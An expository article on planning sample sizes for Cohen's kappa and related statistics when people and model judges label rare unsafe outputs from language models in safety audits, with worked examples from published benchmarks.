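# Sample sizes for kappa when auditing rare unsafe model outputs

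## Unsafe-output labels, raters and the kappa statistic

Developers of large language models and outside evaluators need to know how often a model produces unsafe outputs, such as a usable answer to a request for weapon instructions. They define what counts as unsafe, and people called raters then read a set of the model's responses and label each one "unsafe" or "safe" under that definition. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the usual statistic for checking whether two raters label the same responses in the same way. It measures how much they agree beyond what would be expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

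Raters range from crowd workers to clinicians. For *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow written rules of behaviour, three paid workers from the online platform Prolific labelled each response. *JailMeter* (2026) studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Three annotators labelled 100 randomly chosen responses for that paper. Responses about mental health require raters with clinical training, who are more expensive. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

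A label depends as much on the definition of "unsafe" as on the rater. The *JailMeter* annotators had to decide whether a response gave a complete answer to the malicious question. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automatic methods that use different definitions. One of them, StrongReject, is based on the observation that a response can look compliant but contain nothing useful to an attacker. A response that agrees to help and then gives nonsense is unsafe if the definition counts compliance, but safe if it counts harmful information.

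There is no answer key for whether an output is unsafe, so two people label the same outputs. Artstein and Poesio reason in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that if the two work separately and mostly give the same labels, they have probably understood the definition the same way. If they often differ, either one of them is making mistakes or the definition does not fit the outputs.

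People cannot read hundreds of thousands of responses, so in a large audit a model or classifier, called the judge, labels most of them. To check the judge, the team runs it on responses that people have already labelled and treats it as one more rater. If several people labelled each response, the team usually compares the judge's label with their majority or consensus label.

### From a two-by-two table to kappa

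Suppose raters A and B label the same 200 responses, and each calls half of them unsafe. Every response falls into one of four cells.

| | B: unsafe | B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: unsafe** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **A: safe** | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| **Total** | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of responses on which the two labels match. Here that is the 90 both-unsafe cases plus the 90 both-safe cases, out of 200:

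p_o = (90 + 90) / 200 = 0.90

Some of those matches would occur even if neither rater read a word. Imagine that A and B each toss a coin for every response, with the coin weighted to the rater's own share of unsafe labels. Both shares are 0.5 in this table, so both coins come up "unsafe" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 and both come up "safe" with the same probability. The sum is chance agreement:

p_e = (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.50

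Cohen's kappa takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that two raters could achieve above chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest reading kappa through the disagreements, which many people find easier. A and B disagreed on 10% of the responses. If they had tossed coins, they would have disagreed on 50%. They therefore disagreed one fifth as often as expected by chance, so kappa is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

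Kappa corrects for chance because raw agreement depends heavily on how common each label is. Artstein and Poesio give the case of two coders who each put 95% of items in one category and 5% in the other. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 90.5%, of items, so 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance. The textbook excerpt *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* has a less extreme example, in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects but show no agreement beyond chance.

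For the same reason, a reader cannot convert a published percentage agreement into a kappa without knowing the label frequencies. OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Kappa would be roughly 0.42 to 0.54 if they had labeled half of the responses undesirable, and lower if they had given nearly all the responses the same label.

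A small check in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses almost the same arithmetic as the balanced table. The researchers labelled 80 responses themselves and agreed with their judge's safe-or-unsafe verdict on 91% of them. Taking chance agreement to be 50%, they calculated a kappa of 0.82. They wanted borderline cases, so they had picked prompts on which the judge gave different verdicts to two models' responses. Picking prompts that way tends to make the safe and unsafe labels about equally common, which they would not be in everyday use of a model.

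With three or more raters, researchers often report Fleiss' kappa, which averages agreement over all pairs of raters and estimates chance agreement from their pooled label frequencies. The *JailMeter* annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86.

### Standard errors and intervals

The 200 responses were drawn from a much larger pool, and another 200 would have given a somewhat different kappa. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a proportion p, such as raw agreement, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200), or about 0.021. In an evenly split table, kappa equals 2p − 1, where p is the raw agreement, so its standard error is twice as large, about 0.042.

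A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For A and B, that is 0.80 ± 0.083, or about 0.72 to 0.88. The half-width is the distance from the estimate to either end, here 0.083. If the team repeatedly drew 200 responses and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the kappa that A and B would reach on the whole pool.

Smaller samples give much wider intervals. Vanbelle and colleagues give a teaching example in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate and agree on 17. Kappa is 0.69, with an interval from 0.38 to 1.00, so the true agreement could be anything from mediocre to perfect. They also warn that this kind of interval is unreliable with fewer than about 30 cases or with agreement above 0.90, and that some statistical packages report a standard error computed as if the true kappa were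 zero. For A and B, that standard error would be 0.071 instead of 0.042.

Safety evaluations often use samples small enough for the uncertainty in kappa to matter. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, had six people label 30 responses each. It reported a kappa of 0.71 between people and the judge and 0.76 between pairs of people, and concluded that the judge was about as consistent with people as people were with each other. That may well be right, but the figure for pairs of people comes from only 90 comparisons, and a rough calculation puts the half-width of its confidence interval near 0.14. The data are therefore also compatible with a judge that is noticeably worse than a person, or a little better.

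A single kappa can also hide large differences in performance between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) deals with responses to users who show signs of psychosis. Three model judges had kappas between 0.56 and 0.75 against the human consensus. Their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74 overall, but its kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

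### Reliability and validity

The discussion so far concerns reliability, which is whether raters agree with each other. Validity is whether their labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient, since two witnesses to the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

Kappa does not detect mistakes that both raters make on the same response. Suppose some responses in the balanced table open with a refusal but supply the dangerous instructions three paragraphs later, and both raters skim, see the refusal and write "safe". If 20 of the 90 both-safe cases are of this kind, both raters have missed 20 unsafe outputs, but kappa is still 0.80. More responses of the same sort would narrow the interval around 0.80 without correcting the mistake.

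In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges and several people rated the same 50 responses. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, so a panel of judges could agree among themselves and still pass responses that this clinician would fail. Agreement also varied between pairs of human raters. The study's author and one clinician agreed on 47 of the 50 responses (kappa 0.88), but that clinician and the other independent one reached a kappa of only 0.47. Someone who computed only the first kappa would think the labels much more reliable than someone who computed only the second.

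Repeating a judge's verdicts does not help either. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges, many of them on repeated runs over the same items. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest test–retest reliability they measured, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect repetition. But its repeated verdicts reproduced the same position bias. When it compared two answers in both orders, it chose one position about 69% of the time, whereas a judge without this bias would choose each position 50% of the time.

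The 0.86 reported in *JailMeter* is better evidence that the labels are reliable than that the criterion is objective, though the paper takes it as confirmation of both. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* words its claim more carefully. It measures evaluators against human labels and calls the result "agreement" rather than "correctness", because the human labels may contain errors.

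### How rare unsafe outputs can be

The table for A and B had as many unsafe labels as safe ones. Unsafe outputs are much rarer in natural traffic, meaning the outputs a model produces in real use at their real frequencies. Some of the best published figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI. They used model judges to check about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026 and counted failures per 100,000 model responses. The last column gives the failure rate for the same model on "challenging prompts", which OpenAI collects because they made earlier models misbehave.

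| Type of unsafe output | Per 100,000 responses | Roughly one in | Unsafe on challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 900 | 6.7% |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 1,600 | 21.0% |
| Hate | 39.0 | 2,600 | 5.7% |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 27,000 | 1.3% |

Prevalence, the share of outputs in a pool that are unsafe, therefore depends strongly on the pool. For harassment and self-harm, it is more than 300 times higher on the challenging prompts than in traffic.

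These rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use, because the researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The labels also came from judges, whose mistakes can greatly distort the rates when what they look for is this rare. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 20,000 safe responses would produce five false flags per 100,000, more than the reported rate for self-harm.

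OpenAI's October 2025 report estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are rates of sensitive messages, which are easy to confuse with rates of unsafe outputs. Bad responses to such messages are rarer still, unless the model responds badly to every one.

If A and B checked 200 responses drawn at random from the GPT-5.4 traffic for disallowed sexual content, the most common type in the table, they would see an average of 0.2 cases. About four in five such samples would contain none. To see 100 cases, each rater would have to read about 90,000 responses.

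General advice on sample size is not designed for rare unsafe outputs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a guide to evaluation with model judges, recommends choosing items at random and collecting at least 30 human labels for each condition, which is sensible when both labels appear regularly. *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005), a reference article from physical therapy research, tabulates sample sizes for kappa and lists prevalence among the factors that change its value. The *SpecEval* researchers saw this effect in practice. Most of the responses they tested complied with the rules, and their kappas were low. They attributed this to the imbalanced labels and relied on comparing kappas with one another instead. Their unsafe label was only uncommon, and a sample size that suits a common label may not suit one that appears once in a thousand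 responses, or once in 27,000.

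## Deciding what the labelled cases must show

Two hundred labelled responses, the size of the validation sample for the safety benchmark AIRBench, may be plenty or nearly useless, depending on what a team wants to learn from them. A team that says it validated its labels may have checked how often the model fails, whether the raters apply the definition the same way, how many flagged responses are real failures, or how many real failures the raters or the judge miss. Each question has its own statistic, and each statistic's precision depends on a different count of cases.

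A random sample of 200 responses from a pool in which 1% are unsafe will contain only about two unsafe responses. Even that 1% is about nine times the rate of disallowed sexual content that Williams and colleagues found in ChatGPT traffic. The right-hand column shows how many cases bear on each question. Its figure for flags is based on a judge that catches both unsafe responses and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones.

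| Question | Statistic | Cases that set its precision | Expected number among the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the model fail? | Prevalence | All cases | 200 |
| Do raters apply the definition alike? | Kappa or positive agreement | Cases that at least one rater calls unsafe | 2 or a few more |
| How many flagged cases are real? | Precision of flags | Flagged cases | 4 |
| How many real failures go unnoticed? | Sensitivity | Unsafe cases | 2 |

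### The failure rate

The raters may well find no unsafe response at all. If the true failure rate is p, a random response is safe with probability 1 − p, and all n responses in a sample are safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

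For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 200 clean responses give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3/200, or 1.5%. This bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is at the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% there and has an upper limit of 1.8%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the bound rises to 2.3%.

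The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains it for surgeons who report a series of operations without a death, and credits a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A developer with 200 clean responses is in the same position, and the resulting bound of 1.5% is about 14 times the rate of sexual content in the ChatGPT figures and 400 times the rate for self-harm. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 requires 3,000 clean responses, and lowering it to one in 27,000 requires 81,000.

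How much a clean sample shows also depends on how well the raters recognise unsafe responses. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "zero events" in a drug trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied. If raters recognise only 70% of unsafe responses, the 1.5% bound covers only the failures they would recognise, and the bound on all failures is 1.5%/0.7, or about 2.1%.

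If the raters find two failures in 200 responses, the estimated failure rate is 1%, with an exact 95% binomial interval from 0.12% to 3.57%. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about one in 800 to one in 28. If it were 3.57%, a sample of 200 would contain two or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.12%, the sample would contain two or more only 2.5% of the time.

The more familiar formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives −0.4% to 2.4%. A negative failure rate is impossible, and the upper end is too low. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against it for small evaluations and recommends Bayesian intervals or better-suited frequentist ones. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also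 performed poorly in its comparisons.

The paper's other objection, that evaluation cases are often correlated, also applies to the exact interval and the rule of three. The 330 responses in the *JailMeter* test set came from only 60 malicious questions, which the researchers disguised with 11 attack methods. A model that answers one of those questions under one disguise may also answer it under others, so the 330 responses probably provide less information than 330 unrelated ones would.

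How narrow the interval has to be depends on the rate. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* describes a Swedish study whose planners expected preventable harm in about 5% of hospital admissions and chose 2,000 admissions to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. That margin is reasonable for a rate of 5% but would be useless for a rate of 0.1%. For rare failures, the error relative to the rate matters more, and it depends on the number of failures found. With k failures, the half-width of the interval is roughly 1.96/√k of the estimate, so 100 failures give an estimate to within about 20%.

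### Missed failures, false flags and disagreements

Sensitivity is harder to estimate than the failure rate because only two of the 200 responses are failures. If the judge catches both, its estimated sensitivity is 100%, with an exact interval from 16% to 100%. If it catches one, the interval runs from 1% to 99%. A judge that misses half of all failures would still catch both a quarter of the time. Researchers testing automatic scanners of model transcripts needed 100 confirmed violations.

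Overall accuracy can hide poor sensitivity. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi et al., 2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, tested a safety classifier called FanarGuard on 120 human-labelled cases. FanarGuard classified 101 (84%) correctly, but 96 of the cases were safe, so a classifier that called everything safe would have scored 80%. It found only 7 of the 24 unsafe responses, a sensitivity of 29% (exact interval 13% to 51%).

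The recall figures published in *JailMeter* imply that 73 of the 330 responses in its comparison were unsafe. One of the older evaluation methods found none of them and still had an accuracy of 78%. JailMeter's own method found 69 of the 73, a sensitivity of 95%, with an interval from about 87% to 98%. That interval is narrow enough to be useful because the sample included 73 unsafe responses.

The precision of flags depends heavily on the false-positive rate. *The First Positive* (2022) gives the example of a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false positive, every positive result is real. If it gives one false positive for every 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of positive results are real. Sensitivity has much less effect. Lowering it from 100% to 90% reduces that share from 4.9% to 4.5%.

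If a judge flags none of the 198 safe responses in the sample of 200, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of three. At that rate, if one response in 1,000 is unsafe, the judge would raise about 15 false alarms for every real failure, and only about 6% of its flags would be real. Running the judge over a large pool and having people read 100 of its flags, chosen at random, takes much less work than labelling a larger sample. If 90 of the 100 are real, the 95% confidence interval for the share of real flags has a half-width of about six percentage points, however rare failures are in the pool.

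Kappa is just as fragile when there are only two unsafe responses. If both raters label the same two "unsafe", kappa is 1. If one rater changes one of those labels to "safe", kappa drops to 0.66, although the raters still agree on 99.5% of the responses.

Labelling more responses does not necessarily make the estimate of kappa more precise. Abdelnasser and colleagues had two annotators label the same 1,440 responses for safety and for the variety of Arabic. The 95% interval for kappa was 0.68 to 0.75 for safety. For the variety of Arabic it was 0.23 to 0.59, about five times as wide, even though the annotators agreed on 98% of the responses. Nearly all the responses were in Modern Standard Arabic, which left very few for checking whether the annotators recognised the other varieties in the same way.

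### What a few hundred cases do well

A few hundred cases or fewer are enough to expose an unclear definition. Raters who understand a rule differently will disagree repeatedly, and the team can read each disagreement and rewrite the rule. For example, *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a study of models that handle both text and images, reports an average kappa between pairs of annotators of 0.74 for one broad class of harm, but only 0.63 for malicious image editing within it. According to the paper, agreement was lower because the edited image alone does not always reveal the harmful intent, especially when the change is small. The paper's automatic judge was also less accurate on these images. More labels of the same kind would not have fixed the disagreement, but showing raters the original image might have.

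A team that wants to test its definition should deliberately look for difficult cases rather than sample traffic at random. Nearly all random traffic is obviously safe, so two raters who disagree on half of all borderline responses could still agree on 199 out of 200 responses overall.

Two hundred random cases are also enough to estimate the rate of a common failure. On OpenAI's challenging prompts, 21% of responses counted as harassment. A random sample of 200 responses to those prompts would estimate that rate to within about six percentage points, close enough to tell whether a new model is much better or much worse.

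Small samples can also reveal unexpected kinds of failure. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend reading at least 100 traces (complete records of user sessions) and continuing until new traces stop revealing new kinds of failure. By the rule of three, 100 random traces have about a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a failure that affects 3% of sessions. For a failure that affects one session in 1,000, the chance is only about 10%. Husain and Shankar suggest choosing traces that cover different users and tasks, which should improve the odds of finding failures tied to unusual uses. Even so, a reader may stop seeing new kinds of failure long before the rarest ones appear.

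### How published checks chose their cases

| Source | Labelled cases | How the cases were chosen | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JailMeter* | 100 responses, three raters | At random from 330 responses to jailbreak attacks | 0.86 (Fleiss) |
| *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* | 80 and 104 responses, researchers against judges | From prompts on which the judge rated two models' responses differently | 0.82 and 0.58 |
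| Abdelnasser and colleagues | 500 prompts, two raters | At random from 10,754 prompts collected for the benchmark | 0.82 |
| Husain and Shankar (advice) | 30–50 passes and 30–50 failures in each of two sets | To include enough of both labels | – |

None of these samples was drawn at random from natural traffic, though two were drawn at random from pools the researchers had built. About 22% of the *JailMeter* pool was unsafe, so its sample of 100 responses probably included around 22 unsafe ones, many times more than 100 responses from ordinary traffic would. The researchers had also removed responses with phrases such as "I'm sorry", because most evaluation methods handle refusals easily. The kappa of 0.86 is therefore good evidence about agreement on successful and failed jailbreaks of this kind, but it doesn't measure how often they occur.

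*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* compares people's labels with a judge's, so it does not measure whether two people would agree. The larger of its two sets covers a different error, refusing harmless requests. In that set, the researchers agreed with the judge on 79% of 104 responses. The kappa was 0.58, with a confidence interval half-width of roughly 0.16.

The researchers assumed 50% chance agreement in both sets, which is exactly right if the judge gave each label to half of the responses. If the researchers called a share q unsafe, chance agreement is then 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 for any q. Labelling both responses to each selected prompt would guarantee the judge's even split.

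The way the researchers selected prompts also excluded any prompt for which the judge called both models' responses safe, even if both were in fact unsafe. The sample is useful for testing the judge on borderline cases, as the researchers intended, but it cannot be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity.

Abdelnasser and colleagues had two annotators label 500 prompts as harmful or harmless, and judged the agreement good enough for one annotator to label each of the remaining 10,254. This reduced the labelling work by 48%. The 500 were drawn at random from the same collection, so it is sound to generalise from them to the rest. The two annotators disagreed on 28 of the 500, so a second annotator would probably have disagreed with about 570 of the single labels.

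Those disagreements mattered most for the less common label, which in this collection was "harmless". Both annotators called 390 prompts harmful. At least one called the other 110 harmless, and they disagreed on 28 of those. In an audit of natural traffic, the less common label is "unsafe", so the same overall agreement could leave serious doubt about which outputs are unsafe.

Husain and Shankar advise labelling 100 to 200 examples for each kind of failure, with separate sets for refining the judge and for a final test. Setting a minimum for failures as well as passes ensures that sensitivity can be measured. If the judge catches 45 of 50 failures in the test set, the exact interval for its sensitivity is 78% to 97%. If it catches 27 of 30, the interval is 73% to 98%. Either result would rule out a very poor judge. But the two sets together need 60 to 100 failures, and at one failure in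 1,000, a team sampling traffic at random would have to read 60,000 to 100,000 responses to find them.

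## Computing a sample size for kappa when both labels are common

A team planning an agreement study can either estimate kappa to within a chosen half-width or test whether kappa is above the lowest value the team would accept. The two aims lead to different sample sizes, but both calculations start from the variance of kappa, which is the square of its standard error. Most of the examples below assume a pool in which half of the responses are unsafe, such as a set of jailbreak attempts a team has put together to test its raters.

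### The variance of kappa

In large samples, the variance of kappa is Q/N, where N is the number of responses both raters label and Q depends on the true kappa and on how often each rater uses each label. The standard error is √(Q/N), so a team has to label four times as many responses to halve it.

Cohen's 1960 paper gave a simple version of Q:

Q = p_o(1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)²

This version treats chance agreement, p_e, as known, although the team has to estimate it from the same responses. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published a corrected formula in 1969. According to Cesana and Antonelli (2026), in *Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations*, Fleiss later said that the correct standard error was found only after repeated failures.

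The corrected formula is long, but it becomes much shorter if there are two labels and both raters call the same share π of the responses unsafe:

Q = (1 − κ) × [(1 − κ)(1 − 2κ) + κ(2 − κ) / (2π(1 − π))]

Prevalence enters only through 2π(1 − π), which is how often the raters would disagree by chance. This is 0.5 when the labels are evenly split. For a kappa of 0.6, the formula then gives

Q = 0.4 × [0.4 × (−0.2) + 0.6 × 1.4 / 0.5] = 0.64

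If only 10% of the responses are unsafe, chance disagreement falls to 0.18 and Q rises from 0.640 to 1.835. Both values of Q match the table in Cantor's *Sample-Size Calculations for Cohen's Kappa* (1996). At an even split, the formula simplifies to Q = 1 − κ².

NCSS's *Confidence Intervals for Kappa*, a chapter of the manual for the sample-size program PASS, notes that people still use Cohen's variance formula for planning because it is simple, and that its results are often close to those of the corrected formula. The two formulas give the same result when both labels are equally common. At 10% prevalence and a kappa of 0.6, Cohen's formula gives a variance of 2.06 before dividing by the sample size, which is about 12% too high.

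### Aiming for a half-width

The half-width h of a 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96√(Q/N). Solving for N gives

N = Q × (1.96 / h)²

For a kappa of 0.6 and a half-width of 0.1, the sample size is 0.64 × 19.6², or 246 responses after rounding up. The table shows other cases at an even split.

| Expected kappa | Q | Responses for a half-width of 0.10 | Responses for a half-width of 0.05 | Half-width with 200 responses |
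|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 323 | 1,291 | 0.127 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 246 | 984 | 0.111 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 196 | 784 | 0.099 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 139 | 554 | 0.083 |

The team must guess kappa before measuring it, and an optimistic guess makes the sample too small. A team with no idea what to expect can use the largest Q for its prevalence, which Cantor also tabulates. When the labels are evenly split, the largest Q is 1, and a half-width of 0.1 then requires 385 responses.

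Cesana and Antonelli point out that even with a correct guess, the interval is as narrow as planned only about half the time. If the true kappa is 0.6 but the sample gives 0.55, the team calculates a larger Q and a wider interval. Cesana and Antonelli recommend increasing the sample until the chance of a narrow enough interval is at least 80%. By a rough calculation, that raises the sample from 246 responses to about 265.

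Some calculators take the half-width of the interval as input and others take the full width, and confusing the two changes the answer by a factor of four. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) calculates 784 cases for a kappa of 0.7 and a "precision" of 0.05. The paper describes precision as the width of the interval, but 784 cases give a half-width of 0.05, and a full width of 0.05 would take 3,135.

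The width entered in PASS is the full width of the confidence interval. For a kappa of 0.6 and a width of 0.1, NCSS lists six sample sizes, from 574 to 4,672, for different levels of raw agreement. The figure of 984 assumes 80% raw agreement and 50% chance agreement, so it is the right one for evenly split safe and unsafe labels. The two smaller figures, 574 and 738, assume chance agreement of 25% and 37.5%. With two labels, chance agreement can't be below 50% if both raters label the same share of outputs unsafe, so those figures only suit scales with more categories.

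The sample size also depends on the confidence level. In Cantor's example, two observers each expect to see a behaviour in about 30% of subjects and want a half-width of 0.1. They need 165 subjects for an 80% interval, which extends 1.28 standard errors either way. With the same Q of 1.0, a 95% interval would need 385. Cantor's table of maximum Q values gives 1.07 for that prevalence, which raises the number to 412.

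A large half-width can make a small sample look adequate. *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI* (2026), a validation study of a commercial AI system, had only 59 eligible examinations. For one of the classifications, it used Cohen's version of Q, an expected kappa of 0.35 and a half-width of 0.20 to calculate a required sample size of about 56. The interval would run from 0.15 to 0.55. That may be acceptable in an exploratory study, as the paper describes itself, but an auditor could not use it to determine whether agreement was poor or moderate.

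An auditor usually worries more about kappa being too low than too high. In *Sample Size Requirements for Interval Estimation of the Kappa Statistic* (2010), Donner and Rotondi therefore plan for a chosen lower limit. They also calculate the lower limit to expect from a fixed number of cases, which is useful when a team's labelling budget is already set. With 200 responses split evenly between the two labels and a kappa of 0.6, the large-sample formula gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 0.51.

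### Testing against a minimum

The other method starts from two values of kappa, the minimum the team would accept (say κ₀ = 0.4) and the value it expects (say κ₁ = 0.6). The team will label N responses and conclude that kappa exceeds 0.4 only if the estimate is high enough.

The test's significance level is the probability of concluding that kappa exceeds 0.4 when it is really 0.4. Its power is the probability of reaching that conclusion when kappa is really 0.6, so low power means that good raters often fail the test. Common choices are a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%.

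To keep the significance level at 5%, the team sets the pass mark 1.645 standard errors above the minimum:

pass mark = κ₀ + 1.645√(Q₀/N)

To have 80% power, the expected kappa must lie 0.842 standard errors above the pass mark:

κ₁ − 0.842√(Q₁/N) = pass mark

Q₀ and Q₁ are the values of Q at the two kappas. Combining the equations gives

N = [(1.645√Q₀ + 0.842√Q₁) / (κ₁ − κ₀)]²

At an even split, Q₀ is 0.84 and Q₁ is 0.64, so

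N = [(1.645 × 0.917 + 0.842 × 0.8) / 0.2]² ≈ 119

With 119 responses, the pass mark is about 0.54. A team that observes a kappa of 0.60 passes, but its 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.74. The test needs fewer responses than the 246 required for a half-width of 0.1 because it only has to show that kappa is above 0.4. It gives little information about how far above.

Cesana and Antonelli tabulate sample sizes for many pairs of values. The table below includes some of them for an even split, a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. The column for Flack and colleagues' 1988 method agrees with the formula above. Donner and Eliasziw's 1992 method gives somewhat larger numbers.

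| Minimum kappa | Expected kappa | Flack and colleagues | Donner and Eliasziw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 119 | 130 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 50 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 103 | 116 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 368 | 396 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 83 | 99 |

The sample size depends most on the gap between the expected kappa and the minimum acceptable kappa. With a minimum of 0.6, a team that expects 0.8 plans for 83 responses, and a team that expects 0.7 plans for 368. If the first team's true kappa is 0.7, it has only a 29% chance of passing with 83 responses.

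A two-sided test also checks for a kappa below the minimum. It replaces 1.645 with 1.96, which raises the required sample from 119 responses to 153. Monti and colleagues use a two-sided test with Donner and Eliasziw's method. For a minimum of 0.6 and an expected kappa of 0.7, they need 503 cases, while the formula above would give 471. Cantor reports 131 cases for a one-sided test with a minimum of 0.3 and an expected kappa of 0.5, though his formula gives about 132.

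Setting the minimum kappa at zero makes the required sample very small. Bujang and Baharum (2017), in *Guidelines of the minimum sample size requirements for Cohen's Kappa*, list 20 cases for a minimum of zero and an expected kappa of 0.6, with two evenly split labels. But passing this test shows only that the raters agree more than chance would produce, which is hardly in doubt for people who have read the same definition. Cesana and Antonelli dismiss a minimum of zero for this reason and suggest at least 0.4.

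The same approach works for comparing two kappas. Suppose a team rewrites its definition of "unsafe" and wants to detect a rise in kappa from 0.5 to 0.7. If it tests each version on a separate set of responses, Cantor's method gives 214 responses per version, with a two-sided 5% test, 80% power and an even split.

### Why 200 looks adequate

Many of these calculations give a sample size near 200. With an even split between the labels, 200 responses are enough to estimate a kappa of 0.7 to within 0.10, and more than enough to show that a true kappa of 0.6 exceeds 0.4. Cohen's original paper had an example with 200 cases, which NCSS uses to check its software. The kappa was 0.49, and the half-width of its confidence interval was about 0.11.

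Rotondi's *Sample Size Estimation Functions for Studies of Interobserver Agreement* documents kappaSize, a free package for the statistics language R. One of its examples tests a kappa of 0.4 against 0.6 with 30% prevalence, for which Donner and Eliasziw's formula gives a sample size of 191.

So a team that chooses 200 responses has good precedent, provided its labels are about as common as those in the examples. Even then, 200 is too few to distinguish kappa values that are close together. If the minimum is 0.6 and the true kappa is 0.7, a one-sided test on 200 evenly split responses has a power of about 55%.

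### What the methods assume

For two labels, the choice of method matters less than the number of methods suggests. Flack and colleagues use the table of ratings that gives the kappa estimate its largest possible variance, a precaution that matters for three or more labels. With two labels, if both raters use each label at the same rate, kappa and prevalence determine the whole table, so only one variance is possible.

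Donner and Eliasziw use a goodness-of-fit test. They count the cases that both raters call positive, those that both call negative and those on which the raters differ, and compare these counts with those expected if kappa were at the minimum. At an even split, this is equivalent to replacing Q₁ with Q₀ in the formula above, which raises the required sample size from 119 to 130. *The kappa statistic in reliability studies*, by Sim and Wright, tabulates sample sizes from this method, and kappaSize extends it to up to six raters.

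Most of the methods assume that both raters use each label equally often. Cantor drops this assumption for two raters and two labels, and his table has separate entries for raters who use the labels at different rates. If one rater calls 30% of responses unsafe and the other calls 50% unsafe, for example, they must disagree on at least 20%, and kappa can't exceed 0.6 however many responses they label. A team whose minimum kappa is 0.6 should then train the raters or clarify the definition of unsafe before labeling more responses.

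All the formulas also treat the cases as independent, but responses to the same malicious question often are not. The raters must work independently too. If they discuss difficult responses before labelling them, kappa will rise even if the definition is no clearer.

The normal approximation behind Q/N needs reasonably large counts in every cell of the table. Rotondi's package gives a warning if the expected count in any cell is below five. With 200 responses, a kappa of 0.6 and 10% prevalence, the raters would agree that about 13 responses are unsafe and disagree on about 14, so the package would not give a warning.

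Very small recommended sample sizes are suspect for the same reason. Bujang and Baharum suggest a minimum of about 10 to 30 cases. Their figures of 11 and 28 come from testing kappas of 0.3 and 0.5, respectively, against 0.8 on a five-category scale. In their table for two categories, the same tests need 23 and 54 cases.

Finally, the planner has to supply the prevalence. Published tables cover a limited range, while software accepts whatever value the user enters.

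| Source | Route | Frequencies of the two raters | Lowest prevalence with two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor | Half-width and test | May differ | 10% |
| Cesana and Antonelli | Test | Same | 10% |
| Bujang and Baharum | Test | Same | 50% |
| Rotondi (kappaSize) | Interval and test | Same | User's choice |

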